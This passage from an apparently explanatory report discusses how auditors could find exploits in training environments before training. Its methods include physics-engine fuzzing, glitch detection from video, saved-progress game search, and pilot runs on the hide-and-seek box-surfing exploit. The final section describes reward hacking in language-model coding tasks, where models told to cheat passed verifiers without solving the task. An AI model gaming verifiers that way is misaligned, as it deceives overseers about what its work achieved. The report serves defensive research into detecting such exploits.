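The oracles also miss energy gain, a fault that agents have exploited. Explicit Euler, a crude integration method, makes a simulated spring gain energy but never brings two different starting states to the same end state. The difference between the states grows along with the energy, so the spring passes the forward oracle. It also passes the backward oracle, because the gradients are correct for the motion the engine computes. A spring whose energy nearly triples every second could therefore pass PhyFu's tests, even though a simple energy check would reject it. An auditor could keep PhyFu's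 method of generating states and use an energy limit as the oracle.

### What PhyFu found

Xiao and colleagues tested the physics engines Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble. Each engine simulated two scenes, one of which showed balls bouncing between walls, with 10,000 inputs per scene.

| Engine and scene | Inputs that triggered errors | Hours of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Brax, balls | 1,183 | 28.2 |
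| Brax, factory robot arm | 475 | 23.4 |
| Nimble, balls | 709 | 3.8 |
| Nimble, robot batting balls | 833 | 5.5 |
| Taichi, balls | 1,128 | 1.5 |
| Taichi, jumping elastic object | 455 | 104.1 |
| Warp, balls | 427 | 1.5 |
| Warp, snake of linked rods | 732 | 24.0 |

Xiao and colleagues report 5,932 error-triggering inputs, about 7 per cent of the 80,000, although the rows in the table add up to 5,942. PhyFu also triggered 23 crashes in Taichi's elastic scene, and one in Nimble so persistent that the team switched to an older version. A fuzzer that checked only for crashes would have missed almost all of the errors in the table.

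There are far fewer bugs than inputs, because one mistake in the collision code can spoil hundreds of scenes. By publication, the team had traced seven bugs to their causes with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two. Another 341 inputs had no obvious pattern of error, so the team counted them as possible false alarms. The team also used judgment to set the thresholds, running 1,000 tests, checking for false alarms by hand, adjusting the values and trying again.

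Most of the errors were in gradients. Gradient errors outnumbered motion errors in at least six of the eight scenes. With the balls in Brax, 669 inputs produced a gradient that pointed in the wrong direction, and 145 produced a position error. The robot arm in Brax was an exception, with 71 wrong gradient directions and 227 position errors.

The hide-and-seek agents learned from their rewards and the record of their actions and never used the physics engine's gradients, so errors in those gradients would not have affected them. Two of the four bugs that Xiao and colleagues describe in detail are errors of this kind. Taichi's compiler produced the right motion but the wrong gradients. Warp reused stored GPU programs in a way that sometimes broke the backward calculation, so some gradients came out as zero.

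An auditor still shouldn't discard every gradient error without reading it, because some can come from an object passing through a wall. If PhyFu changes a ramp's depth in a 20-centimetre wall from 9.9 to 10.1 centimetres, an engine that separates objects by the shortest route will push the ramp out on the far side instead of the near side. The gradient describes only small changes on that side, so following it may never bring the ramp back, and PhyFu would report a gradient error.

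Other gradient errors may not be bugs. Colliding balls are a standard example of chaotic motion, in which tiny differences grow rapidly, so the search can fail in a long simulation even if the engine is correct. Xiao and colleagues consider the no-chaos assumption easy to satisfy in ordinary use, and short simulations may well satisfy it. But the balls in Brax and Taichi produced the two highest error counts in the table, so it would be worth checking how many of those errors also appear in shorter runs.

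### Two bugs that an agent could use

Nimble's bug is the more promising one for an agent to exploit. When bodies collide, the engine calculates an impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts) and uses it to change their velocities. If several objects collided at once, Nimble applied the impulse between each colliding pair twice.

Suppose that during such a pile-up a 1-kilogram ball moving at 2 metres per second hits an identical ball at rest, and the collision should conserve kinetic energy. An impulse of 2 newton-seconds would stop the first ball and send the second away at 2 metres per second. If the engine applies that impulse twice, the first ball bounces back at 2 metres per second and the second leaves at 4, which raises the total kinetic energy from 2 joules to 10.

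Xiao and colleagues describe the effect as a doubling of the system's total momentum. In this example, though, the extra impulses on the two balls cancel and the total momentum doesn't change, so an auditor would need to check energy as well. An agent rewarded for hitting objects as far as possible could learn to arrange pile-ups. A scripted test with one collision at a time would never reveal the bug. PhyFu's ordering of seeds helped most with the balls in Brax and Nimble, where some errors required several simultaneous collisions that randomly chosen seeds rarely produced.

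Brax modelled contact only at the end of each time step, even if two objects had touched earlier in the step. Several older exploits, such as the soft robots that sank into the ground and bounced, relied on much the same weakness. A Brax user found the problem independently after getting poor training results, and the developers called it "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators". People therefore knew about the weakness without fuzzing, but fuzzing could still show how much it matters in a particular game by finding the speeds and shapes that let one object sink deep into another.

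Xiao and colleagues trained no agents, so they did not show that an agent could exploit either bug. An agent can exploit a bug only if its own actions can reach the faulty state and the resulting motion increases its reward. An auditor with thousands of error reports could start by sorting them by effects that might increase an agent's reward, such as extra speed, extra height or an object outside the arena. Watching the top 50 would be worth an afternoon and would not require tracing any bug to its cause.

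### Comparing two engines

In a preliminary study, Xiao and colleagues tried the alternative of giving two engines the same starting state and reporting any disagreement. They rejected it because correct engines also disagree.

One reason is that engines solve the equations of motion in different ways. Some use implicit Euler, which calculates each step from the forces at the end of that step. Each step divides a simulated spring's energy by (1 + h²ω²), where h is the step length and ω is the spring's angular frequency. With steps of 0.01 seconds and a frequency of 10 radians per second, only 37 per cent of the energy remains after one second. An engine that uses semi-implicit Euler, MuJoCo's default, stays within about 5 per cent of the original energy. Their energies differ by a factor of more than two, although neither engine contains a programming mistake.

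Engines may also model the same material differently. Xiao and colleagues give the example of two accepted models of elastic solids that calculate different internal stresses for the same deformation. A tolerance loose enough to allow for such differences would hide many real bugs.

Comparing two engines can also miss a flaw that both share. If both check for contact only at the end of each step, both could let a fast ball pass through a thin wall, and their results would agree.

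Comparing a simulator with a real robot avoids the problem of choosing between engines. *RoboFuzz* describes a fuzzer for robot software that collects states from both a real robot and a simulator to find discrepancies. A team that simulates a robot it owns could do the same. The hide-and-seek environment has no physical counterpart, although a team could check a few of its collisions with a wooden ramp and a heavy box.

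### A collision detector that missed collisions

Fuzzing is common in robotics, but it often tests the robot's software. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, describes PHYS-FUZZ, which finds dangerous navigation in simulators such as Gazebo by using the robot's size, path and time to impact. Such a test relies on the simulator's output to show what happened.

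*ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used fuzzing to test the simulator itself, specifically the collision detector in Carla, a widely used driving simulator. Its oracle was that the detector should report a collision if the boxes enclosing a car and another road user overlap by more than a threshold. In one example, the corner of a car hit the back wheel of a bicycle and knocked it over, and Carla reported nothing. In others, the car sent the bicycle flying.

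Fu and colleagues' fuzzer starts with scenes in which a collision is certain, such as a fast car behind a slow one. It then changes the angle, speed and distance in small steps, and moves on after too many scenes without a collision. In 36 hours it found 473 missed collisions of ten types. It found 148 when it started from scenes without collisions, and 65 when it started from collisions but made random changes. DriveFuzz, an existing fuzzer to which they added the same oracle, found 12. Carla's developers confirmed all the missed collisions.

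The detector missed glancing collisions most often. In the lane-change tests, it missed fewer than 1 per cent of collisions at an angle of zero but about 15 per cent at the most extreme angles. An agent that loses points for every reported collision and gains them for arriving early would therefore have an incentive to clip other cars while passing. Fu and colleagues did not train an agent to test this.

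The fault in these scenes is in a calculation that turns physical events into reward. The physics itself may be correct, since the bicycle does fall over. Hide-and-seek also has such a calculation, which checks whether a seeker can see a hider. An auditor could place agents, boxes and walls at random, calculate the lines of sight with separate code, and compare the results with the simulator's. Baker and colleagues report no fault in their visibility check, but an error in it would give one of the teams a point per time step.

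The starting scenes could also determine whether a fuzzer finds the exploit that let a ramp leave the arena. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ramp gets through the wall only if it is within half a metre of both walls at a corner, at an angle within a 2-degree range, and under a push in the strongest third. If the fuzzer places the ramp anywhere in an 18-metre square, about one input in 175,000 meets all three conditions, and 10,000 inputs have a 6 per cent chance of including one. If every input starts with the ramp in a corner, about one in 540 meets the other two conditions, and the same 10,000 inputs should produce about 18 escapes. An auditor who didn't know about the exploit could still choose corners, because an object there touches several surfaces at once.

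### Recognising bad physics on video

Each of these oracles detects only the faults that somebody thought to define. A model that could detect impossible motion in recordings would be more general and could check far more footage than a person.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, tested this idea on 1,000 clips of games, half of which showed a physics failure. Violations of gravity, such as a police car hovering over a street, made up 40 per cent of the failures. The best method judged 69.2 per cent of the clips correctly, where guessing would get 50. It asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how natural the motion looked on a five-level scale. A more direct prompt to Gemini reached only 56.8 per cent. (A higher figure in the same study, 89.5 per cent, is for identifying which physical rule a clip violates.)

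The best method caught 311 of the 500 faulty clips and wrongly flagged about 119 of the 500 sound ones. That rate of false alarms would be a serious problem in an audit, where exploits are rare. If 10 clips out of 10,000 showed an exploit, the method would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag almost 2,400 others.

General models newer than Gemini 1.5 Pro have not clearly solved the problem. *Principia* (2026) tested whether models could detect violations of physical relationships in real and rendered videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 54.5 per cent of the time on average, and Gemini 3 Flash 66.1 per cent. Li and colleagues used different clips, so these scores don't show that models have got worse. *PhysMRV* (2026) also describes current models as well below human level at judging whether events are physically plausible.

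Specialised detectors seem to perform much better. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector based on five geometric properties of how an image-recognition network represents successive frames. It scored 98.3 per cent on one benchmark of implausible videos and 93.3 per cent on another, IntPhys2, while the paper reports that GPT-4o and Gemini performed near chance. IntPhys2 tests, among other things, whether solid objects stay solid and hidden objects continue to exist. Such a detector might well flag a ramp passing through a wall, though the crude graphics of a training environment could confuse it.

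An auditor also needs to know where in a long recording to look. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026) tests whether models can find glitches in raw gameplay footage, describe them and identify when they occur. The paper calls its benchmark highly challenging for current models.

Video might still help detect box surfing, which conservation checks catch only if the auditor handles the agent's push carefully. Li and colleagues describe a failure in which a person moves a stationary kayak forward by running inside it. The game treats a force from inside the kayak as external, and something very similar happens when an agent pushes a box along while standing on it. A model that flagged the kayak might therefore flag box surfing too.

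The model would need video, because a still frame of surfing just shows an agent standing on a box. *RefGlitch-Bench* (2026), which tests glitch detection in single frames, shows this limit. For its real gameplay footage, annotators labelled a frame as faulty only if the glitch was visible in that frame, so some frames from faulty videos counted as normal. The model would also need information about the agent's body, because a small drone that grips a box and flies forward would produce almost the same video without breaking any physical law.

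People can miss physics failures too. In a survey of 32 software practitioners by Li and colleagues, 87.5 per cent said these failures are hard to notice with the naked eye. Most respondents had no more than two years' experience, and fewer than a fifth said they were familiar with physics engines, so specialists might do better.

### Would fuzzing have caught the known exploits?

PhyFu as published would probably have been little help in finding the exploit in which hiders forced a ramp out of the arena. Xiao and colleagues did not test MuJoCo, and they list it among the conventional engines, which mainly run forwards, whereas PhyFu needs gradients for its search. The friction in hide-and-seek would also cause false alarms. A simpler fuzzer that started with ramps in corners, pushed them at random and reported any that left the arena would probably have found the exploit. This assumes that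 the brief published descriptions of the exploit are right about its cause.

Seekers who launched themselves from ramps are a less certain case. A fuzzer that ran agents at ramps from random directions would very likely have produced some launches, but because their cause is unknown, we can't say whether the fuzzer would have identified an engine error.

Older engine errors also vary in how easily fuzzing could have found them. PhyFu's own oracles would have missed the energy that Karl Sims's swimmers gained by twitching, but an energy limit would have caught it if the fuzzer had included small, fast-moving parts. A fuzzer would have found the error behind the vibrating soft robots only if it had varied the number of cells in the body. It could have found the overflow in Robert Feldt's aircraft-brake simulator quickly by trying very large brake pressures and checking that a harder pull on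 the cable never registered as a weaker one. All these conclusions are inferences from the reported causes.

Newer tools could make better use of such old cases. In *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), language-model agents studied past bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and looked for similar mistakes in other browsers' engines. Starting from 100 old bugs, with a budget of $1,000 per engine, they found 14 bugs in Apple's JavaScriptCore and five, including a duplicate, in Mozilla's SpiderMonkey. An auditor could try this on physics engines by giving the agents Nimble's doubled impulses and asking them to check how MuJoCo handles simultaneous collisions. Physics engines are very different from JavaScript engines, so the success rate might not carry over.

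Fuzzing the physics engine would not have revealed the design gaps behind box surfing, the trapping of frozen seekers or the hiders who ran away behind a box. The engine computed the right motion in each case, so even a perfect physics oracle would have found no error. Li and colleagues similarly criticize PhyFu for struggling with bugs that arise when an application's own logic, the physics engine and the user's inputs interact.

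PhyFu's design makes surfing especially hard to detect. Every test applies outside forces to the simulated bodies, and these forces aren't expected to produce a reaction on any other body. An agent's move action reaches the engine as the same kind of force. The engine has no information about whether the force represents wind, a rope or legs, and only legs need something to stand on. To expose the exploit, a fuzzer would have to generate moves and grabs in the full game, with an oracle for what those actions should be able to do.

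## Could automated play have reached the exploits before full training?

A program that plays the whole game can move, grab objects and lock them, so it can trigger faults in the rules as well as in the physics. But box surfing takes several of those actions in the right order, and the program sees few signs of the exploit until it has done most of them. The time it takes to find that sequence depends heavily on how the program searches.

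### Why random play gets stuck

Suppose an exploit takes four steps, and a program that acts at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing each one. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has to get all four right in a row, which takes about

1,000⁴ = 10¹²

tries on average. If it can save its position after each success and carry on from there, it needs about 1,000 tries per step, or 4,000 in all.

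Once the hiders have locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, box surfing breaks down into roughly these steps:

1. The seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp.
2. It climbs the ramp and gets onto the box.
3. It grabs the box beneath it and pushes itself along.
4. It steers the box to the fort and jumps in.

The odds of 1 in 1,000 are invented, and the real ones would differ from step to step. Dragging and steering are probably the hardest for a random player because random pushes mostly cancel out. An agent that moved 10 centimetres per time step in a constant direction would cover 14.4 metres in the 144 time steps after the preparation phase. If it picked a random direction at every time step, it would typically end up about √144 × 0.1 = 1.2 metres from where it started. An agent that switches its grab on or off at random also has only about a one in a million chance of holding on to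 a box for 20 time steps in a row.

Repeating each random action for 20 steps is an easy improvement. The agent then holds a grab long enough for it to be useful, and typically ends up more than 5 metres away. Each stage of the chain becomes more likely, but the program still has to complete the whole chain within one episode.

Some of the hide-and-seek exploits hardly require a chain of actions. In the food protection game, a hider that bumps into a frozen seeker will push it. Random play would very likely produce such a collision early, and a check that frozen agents stay put would detect the movement. A random hider that repeats its actions would probably also carry a box out of the arena occasionally, which a check on positions would detect.

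### Saving progress

Fuzzers for ordinary software already save a kind of progress. *SandPuppy*, by Paliath, Trickel and colleagues, explains how a popular fuzzer called AFL does this through coverage-guided fuzzing. AFL adds instructions to a program that record each jump from one block of code to another. It then makes random changes to an input, runs the program, and keeps the changed input if it caused a jump that no earlier input had caused. The inputs it keeps become the starting points for further changes.

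Players can make most of their progress in a game without running any new code. Consider a maze program with one branch of code for each direction. After a few inputs the fuzzer has used all four branches, and from then on the record of which code has run is the same whether the player is at the entrance or one square from the exit. Hide-and-seek would have the same problem. The grab function runs the same lines whether the box is in front of the agent or under it, so the fuzzer would not count an input that led to surfing as new.

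*Ijon* (2020) introduced a workaround for this in which a person adds a hint to the code, usually a single line, that reports part of the program's internal state to the fuzzer. In the maze, the hint reports the player's coordinates, so the fuzzer counts every new square as progress and keeps the input that reached it. With hints like these, a fuzzer could complete levels of Super Mario Bros.

*Nyx-Net* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021) sped up the same search by saving the state of the whole machine partway through a level. Suppose a sequence of 120 inputs gets Mario to a difficult jump. The fuzzer can save the state after 100 inputs and try many versions of the last 20 without replaying the first 100. In the "aggressive" setting, it first saves near the end of the sequence, then moves the save point one input earlier whenever 50 attempts produce nothing new. The "balanced" setting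 spreads its save points more widely.

The table gives the median time to finish four of the 31 levels, in hours, minutes and seconds, over three runs.

| Level | Ijon | Nyx-Net, no saves within a level | Nyx-Net, balanced | Nyx-Net, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 0:46:35 | 0:17:53 | 0:07:36 | 0:04:21 |
| 2-3 | 1:47:13 | 0:34:42 | 0:08:27 | 0:03:36 |
| 8-1 | 11:10:34 (two runs of three) | 3:57:19 | 1:24:57 | 0:49:27 |
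| 2-1 | never | 11:21:19 (one run of three) | 3:12:49 (one run of three) | never |

On average, Nyx-Net's aggressive setting finished levels 11 times as fast as Ijon. With 52 processor cores, Nyx-Net found a way through the first level in under 26 seconds, the time an expert needs to play it once at normal speed.

Level 2-1 matters most for an audit because a search with no training found an exploit there. Ijon never finished the level, and its developers thought it might be impossible. Nyx-Net finished it using a glitch that lets Mario jump off a wall. Ijon had occasionally used the same glitch to escape from pits.

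However, the search didn't find the glitch reliably. Schumilo and colleagues write that Nyx-Net does this "routinely", but it succeeded in one of three runs with each of two settings, and in none of three with the aggressive setting, which was the fastest on most other levels. The aggressive setting may have failed because saving near the end of a sequence leaves little room to back up and try another route, although three runs are too few to tell. If two successes in nine is typical, an auditor who ran the search ten times would still have about an 8 per cent chance of missing the glitch.

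Saving progress should be easier in hide-and-seek than in Mario, because a script can save and restore MuJoCo's state without copying a whole machine.

### Deciding what counts as progress

A blog post by Antithesis, a software-testing company, describes Mario's world as mostly linear, with the victory screen at the far end. Moving right is therefore a good sign of progress. Hide-and-seek has no such direction. A seeker outside a fort has to walk away from it to fetch a box, then take the box to a distant ramp before it can surf back. A search that treated closeness to the fort as progress would keep the seeker at the wall.

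Tracking everything doesn't work either. If the 18-metre arena is divided into one-metre squares, a seeker can be in any of 324. A seeker and one box can be arranged in about 105,000 ways, and adding both ramps raises that to 11 billion. Almost every state the search reaches is then new, so novelty can't guide it. Paliath and colleagues likewise warn that hints about too many variables overwhelm a fuzzer.

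Their tool, SandPuppy, chooses the variables automatically. It runs the program on many inputs, records how the program's whole-number variables change, and picks out those that seem to describe its state, such as counters, lists of named options, and pairs that belong together like a player's coordinates. SandPuppy can solve mazes and Mario levels without human hints. Positions in hide-and-seek aren't whole numbers, so an auditor would have to round them to a grid before using SandPuppy there, but that would be simple.

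*AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1, to write the hints instead. They ran the fuzzer three times for eight hours on each of 28 Mario levels, and it solved 18. On those levels, the search took 4% less time on average than with hints from Ijon's developers, so the model's hints were about as good.

The hints were much less useful for finding bugs. When Vadayath and colleagues tested them on a standard collection of faults in real software, the fuzzer triggered 16 bugs faster with hints and 18 more slowly. Hints written by people did no better. Part of the problem is that a hint keeps directing the fuzzer to the same code after there is nothing left to find there. In one case, the fuzzer reached the faulty code 4 million times before it triggered the bug, and almost 64 million times by the end of the day.

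The results on real bugs are probably a better guide than the Mario results to how hints would affect an audit, because the location of an exploit, unlike the end of a Mario level, isn't known in advance. Ijon's developers recommend running a second fuzzer without hints alongside the hinted one and letting the two exchange promising inputs, which would limit the damage from a bad hint.

### Agents rewarded for novelty

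Baker and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in the hide-and-seek environment itself. To compare competition with curiosity, they trained some agents with no opponents and no game to win. The agents earned a reward for reaching states they had seldom visited:

reward = 0.1 / √N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times state s has been visited. The reward is 0.1 for the first visit to a state and 0.01 for the hundredth. Baker and colleagues sorted each measurement into one of 30 bins so that the program could count visits, and started everything in one quarter of the arena so that the agents had new areas to explore.

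The result depended on what counted as a state. When the state included only the boxes' positions, a lone agent learned to get around the arena and consistently handled objects. When it also included the boxes' rotation and velocity, the agent moved much less, and it moved the boxes even less. The same happened with one to three agents and the full state of the game. This may be because an agent can collect reward without pushing a box anywhere if turning it a few degrees counts as a new state.

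Baker and colleagues also tried random network distillation, a method designed for large states. One neural network with random, fixed settings turns each state into a list of numbers, and another learns to predict that list. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar states, so the size of the error can be used as a reward for novelty. The method did slightly better than counting in the full state. They conclude that counting requires someone to identify the "interesting" dimensions by hand, which is what Ijon's hints do.

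"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" doesn't report that any of these agents surfed, but an auditor can conclude little from that. For four of the five follow-up tests, the curious agents trained without ramps, so they had no ordinary way to get onto a box. Even with ramps, an agent rewarded for moving boxes to new places would have had no reason to ride a box, since dragging it across the floor earns just as much reward.

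A more useful state for an audit would record only what the agent is standing on (the floor, a ramp, a box or nothing), what it is holding (nothing, a box or a ramp), and whether the object under it is moving. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, some of them impossible. Box surfing has its own combination, in which the agent stands on a moving box and holds a box. A search rewarded for covering all 24 would be rewarded for finding it, and a person could watch a clip of each combination in a few minutes.

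As with scripted tests, someone still has to put "standing on a box" on the list, but the search spares the auditor from working out how an agent would get onto one. It also reports only states the agent can reach, as long as each attempt begins from a legitimate start.

### Exploits that such searches have found

The best-documented exploits found by saving progress come from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and collects keys and treasure. Points are so far apart that random play rarely earns any.

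*Go-Explore* (2019) describes an agent that keeps an archive of the places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It shrinks the screen to a crude picture and treats matching pictures as the same place, so it needs no game-specific hints. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the highest-scoring sequence exploited the "treasure room curse", the little-known bug that lets a player stay in the treasure room and keep collecting points. The researchers had to filter out those sequences so the bug wouldn't inflate their scores.

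That is 89 per cent of the runs, whereas the Q*bert bug worth almost a million points appeared in only one of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' three long runs. The games differ, so the comparison is loose. But both bugs gave so many points that anyone who sorted the runs by score and watched the best ones would have seen them.

Other faults appear only after a lot of successful play. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, reports that the game's score rolls over if it gets high enough, and that no earlier agent had come close to that score. It also reports a bug in the library that researchers use to run the game. The bug, which is not in the original game, stops an agent on its last life from moving on to the next level. Dying carried no penalty, so one version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance. As a result,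 it often reached the treasure room on its last life and got stuck there. The researchers therefore ended that version's episodes at the first death.

The free deaths are a design gap much like the driving game's reset, and random play would have produced plenty of them. The bug on the last life is harder to reach because an agent has to get through the whole level first.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), published seven years after the first Go-Explore paper, reports another way to earn unlimited reward in the same game. An agent carrying a key jumps left from a rope and hits a platform where a skull rolls back and forth. The game takes the key and gives a reward, as though the agent had used it. A new key appears in the first room after a while, so the agent can fetch it and repeat the trick forever. The paper calls the bug previously undocumented. An auditor who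 has found one exploit in a game therefore can't assume that the search has found the rest, even after years of work on that game.

The bug also kept the search stuck on one level, where it could collect reward indefinitely. The search runs many copies of the game at once, so the researchers added a check that replaces any copy that triggers the bug with one that hasn't. An auditing team would similarly need to fix or block each exploit before searching again, or the search would keep returning the same one.

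A sequence of actions that works once may not work reliably for an agent. Go-Explore explored a deterministic version of the game, where the same actions always have the same result, and made its solutions robust in a separate training phase. Hide-and-seek changes its walls and starting positions every episode. An auditor who found a way into a fort could replay it 100 times with small changes to the pushes and the layout. A route that works in 60 of those replays deserves attention before one that works in two.

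### Testers that learn

Game companies have a practical reason to do this kind of search, because players will find exploits that their testers miss. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023) cites a 2005 paper on testing commercial games by active learning, in which a program uses earlier results to choose its next test.

In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at Electronic Arts added reinforcement learning agents to a testing system that otherwise relied on human players and scripts. They report that the agents increased test coverage and found exploits, bugs and other unintended ways to play in several types of game.

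The person running the tests defines the reward, which can differ from the game's own. For hide-and-seek, an auditor could train one agent to get as high as possible, another to get objects out of the arena, and a third to reach the far side of a wall. These goals are much simpler than beating an opponent who is also learning, so the agents should need far less training. An agent rewarded for height would have a good chance of finding the ramp launch, but none of the three goals gives an agent a reason to surf on a box.

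A tester that plays well can still fail to report what it did. TestFlows' *Testing Super Mario Using a Behavior Model Autonomously (Part 1)* proposes having one program explore the game while a separate model of how Mario should behave checks every step. The checks have to be written only once and work with any program that plays the game, so random players, fuzzers and learning agents could all share them in an audit. For a game as open-ended as hide-and-seek, writing the model of correct behaviour would be most of the work.

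### Pilot training runs

The most obvious kind of automated play is a short training run, in which the team trains the real agents with the real reward and watches what they do. The team does not need to guess where the exploit is, because the agents move towards whatever earns reward.

A pilot run works well for exploits that pay from the start. Robert Feldt's evolved brake controllers got nearly perfect scores almost at once by overflowing the simulator's memory, so a pilot lasting a few generations would have revealed the problem. (His experiment more or less was that pilot.)

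Box surfing emerged after about 380 million episodes, and the agents needed about 458 million to reach the last of the six stages. A pilot run a tenth as long would have ended at 46 million, when hiders had learned to build forts but seekers had not yet learned to use ramps. One a quarter as long would have ended just after hiders began locking the ramps away. At the default run's pace of 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours, box surfing would take about 98 hours to appear. By then the team would have done 83 per cent of the training that the audit was supposed to precede.

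Using less computation for each episode or update might not have helped. The batch size is the amount of recorded play that the algorithm averages over each time it adjusts the policy, and a smaller batch needs less computing power but gives a noisier adjustment. Baker and colleagues' default was 64,000 chunks of ten time steps each. With 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more episodes to reach ramp defence, although training took longer. With 16,000 or 8,000, the experiments "never converged". An auditor who cut the batch to an eighth to save money would never have seen some of the strategies.

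Other parts of the training setup could cause the same problem. During training, a second network estimates how well each situation will turn out, and Baker and colleagues gave it information about the whole arena, including what the agents couldn't see. When they limited this network to what each agent could see, training with the same amount of computing never got past ramp use.

Simplifying the arena can also be risky. With random walls, all six stages still emerged when the researchers fixed the game at one hider, one seeker and seven boxes of set shapes. Without walls, only four emerged with teams of one to three, and only two in one-against-one games. So a pilot could have simplified the players and boxes but not the walls. Nobody could have known that without running the experiments, and an auditor building the simplest possible arena would have removed the walls first.

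A low-compute pilot run would therefore probably have missed box surfing. It would have been more likely to catch hiders running off behind boxes, which is rare but requires no skill from the seekers.

### How competition hides an exploit

Box surfing was possible from the first episode. Over the next 380 million episodes, the physics and rules stayed the same and only the other players' behaviour changed. In an autocurriculum, an exploit can go unused until an opponent's behaviour makes it worth learning.

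Some invented timings show why. Suppose a seeker that drags a ramp to the fort gets in after 30 of the 144 scoring steps and sees the hiders from then on. It earns −30 + 114 = 84 points. A seeker that surfs needs 60 steps and earns −60 + 84 = 24. While the ramps are free, surfing earns 60 points less than dragging a ramp, so any seeker that happened to surf would become less likely to do it again. Once the hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena, a seeker that stays outside the fort earns −144, which is 168 points less than it would earn by surfing.

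Before the hiders learned to build forts, the seekers had no closed shelter to get into. Training longer against weak hiders would not have helped, because the seekers had no reason to surf until the hiders became more skilled.

This also limits what an auditor can conclude from a pilot run in which no exploits appear. If agents haven't used an exploit after 100 million episodes, it may be impossible, too hard to find, or not yet worth using, and their behaviour looks the same in all three cases.

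### Starting from the locked ramps

An auditor can start before the hiders have learned anything. A script can set up the position, with both ramps locked at the edge of the arena, a hider standing still inside a closed fort of locked boxes, and a few loose boxes left around. The search then controls a single seeker and looks for any sequence of actions that lets it see the hider. The auditor can specify this goal without referring to boxes or surfing, and doesn't need to write a new oracle because the game already checks whether a seeker can see a hider.

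A good starting position alone isn't enough to avoid most of the training. After the hiders began locking the ramps, the seekers still took another 270 million episodes to learn surfing, even though it now gave them an advantage. An auditor who ran ordinary training from the point where the ramps were locked would have skipped only the first 110 million of the 380 million episodes, or 29 per cent.

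The rest of the saving has to come from keeping partial progress. Suppose the search records which two-metre square the seeker is in, which square one loose box is in, and whether the seeker is at the height of the floor, a box or something higher. With 81 squares, that gives 81 × 81 × 3, or about 20,000 combinations, few enough to explore thoroughly. One of them is a box beside a ramp, which the search can save and continue from. Another is a seeker on top of a box in the middle of the arena, where there is no ramp it could have climbed.

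With a 1 in 1,000 chance per step, the four steps would take about 4,000 tries. If each step were a hundred times harder, they would take 400,000, about a thousandth of the episodes the agents needed. These odds are guesses, and nobody has published such a search in hide-and-seek. But Nyx-Net's results in Mario and Go-Explore's in Montezuma's Revenge suggest that this kind of search can easily find chains of this length, and I expect it would find surfing within a day on one large computer.

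Automated play would probably find other routes first. The seeker might squeeze through a gap between two boxes or see the hider from the top of a locked ramp. The auditor would have to close each route and start again, and might give up before getting to the interesting one.

### What the auditor has to foresee

Locked ramps are exactly the position in which surfing is useful, but an auditor could have chosen them as a starting point without hindsight, because the designers expected ramp defence to be the last stage. The auditor only had to ask the designers how they thought the game would end, build that position, and search for a way to break it. The same question makes sense for any competitive game, and the more certain the designers are that a position is safe, the more an auditor can learn by attacking it.

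If the designers cannot predict which strategies will emerge by the end of training, the auditor can alternate searches between the two sides. In hide-and-seek, the first search looks for a way into a simple fort and finds that the seekers can use the ramp. The second looks for something the hiders could do beforehand to stop this, and finds that they can lock the ramp. The auditor then searches again for the seekers, with the ramp locked. This imitates the autocurriculum without fully training either side. It is less reliable, however, because a defence that stops one recorded attack may fail against a slightly different one, and the auditor could spend weeks searching positions that trained agents would never reach.

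A search from any one starting position would also miss some exploits. Ramp launching needs a ramp near a wall worth getting over, so a search that starts with both ramps locked at the far edge of the arena would probably miss it. With a free ramp beside the fort, the search would keep finding the ordinary jump that the designers had accepted. An auditor looking for a way that hiders could force a ramp through the outer wall could control the hiders and search for anything that keeps the seekers from using a ramp. The search would find locking first because it is much easier, so the auditor would probably have to forbid locking and keep searching to see a ramp leave the arena.

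In the food protection game, the hiders pushed the frozen seekers into a corner, although the designers had expected them to build a large fort over the food. An auditor who relied on that expectation would have built the fort, searched for ways into it, and missed the hiders' strategy. To find that strategy, the search would have had to control the hiders from the first step of the episode, with the game's real objective of keeping the food uneaten, against seekers competent enough to reach the food and eat it.

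## What have audits of training environments caught in practice?

Nobody has published a search of the hide-and-seek game for exploits before training, but several companies that train language models now search their own environments for exploits. These environments are software tasks rather than simulated physics, but the results still show how much an audit finds and how much comes to light only in training.

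In a typical task, a language model has to fix a bug. The model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where it can read files and run commands. When it finishes, a program called a verifier runs tests and turns the result into a reward. Most tasks come with a reference solution that the task's makers accept as correct. An exploit is work that passes the verifier without accomplishing the task, such as code that gives the right answer only for the test inputs.

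### Agents told to cheat

Checking thousands of tasks by hand would take too long, so auditors use language models as attackers. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,968 tasks from five collections and told them to pass the verifier without solving the task. The models could read the task description but not the verifier's code, and they found exploits in 323 tasks, or 16 per cent.

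A model told to cheat sometimes solves the task properly instead, so a pass doesn't prove that an exploit exists. Another language model reviewed the 4,848 passing attempts and classed 75 per cent of them as exploits. Zhong and colleagues checked the first 49 exploitable environments by hand and found no false alarms.

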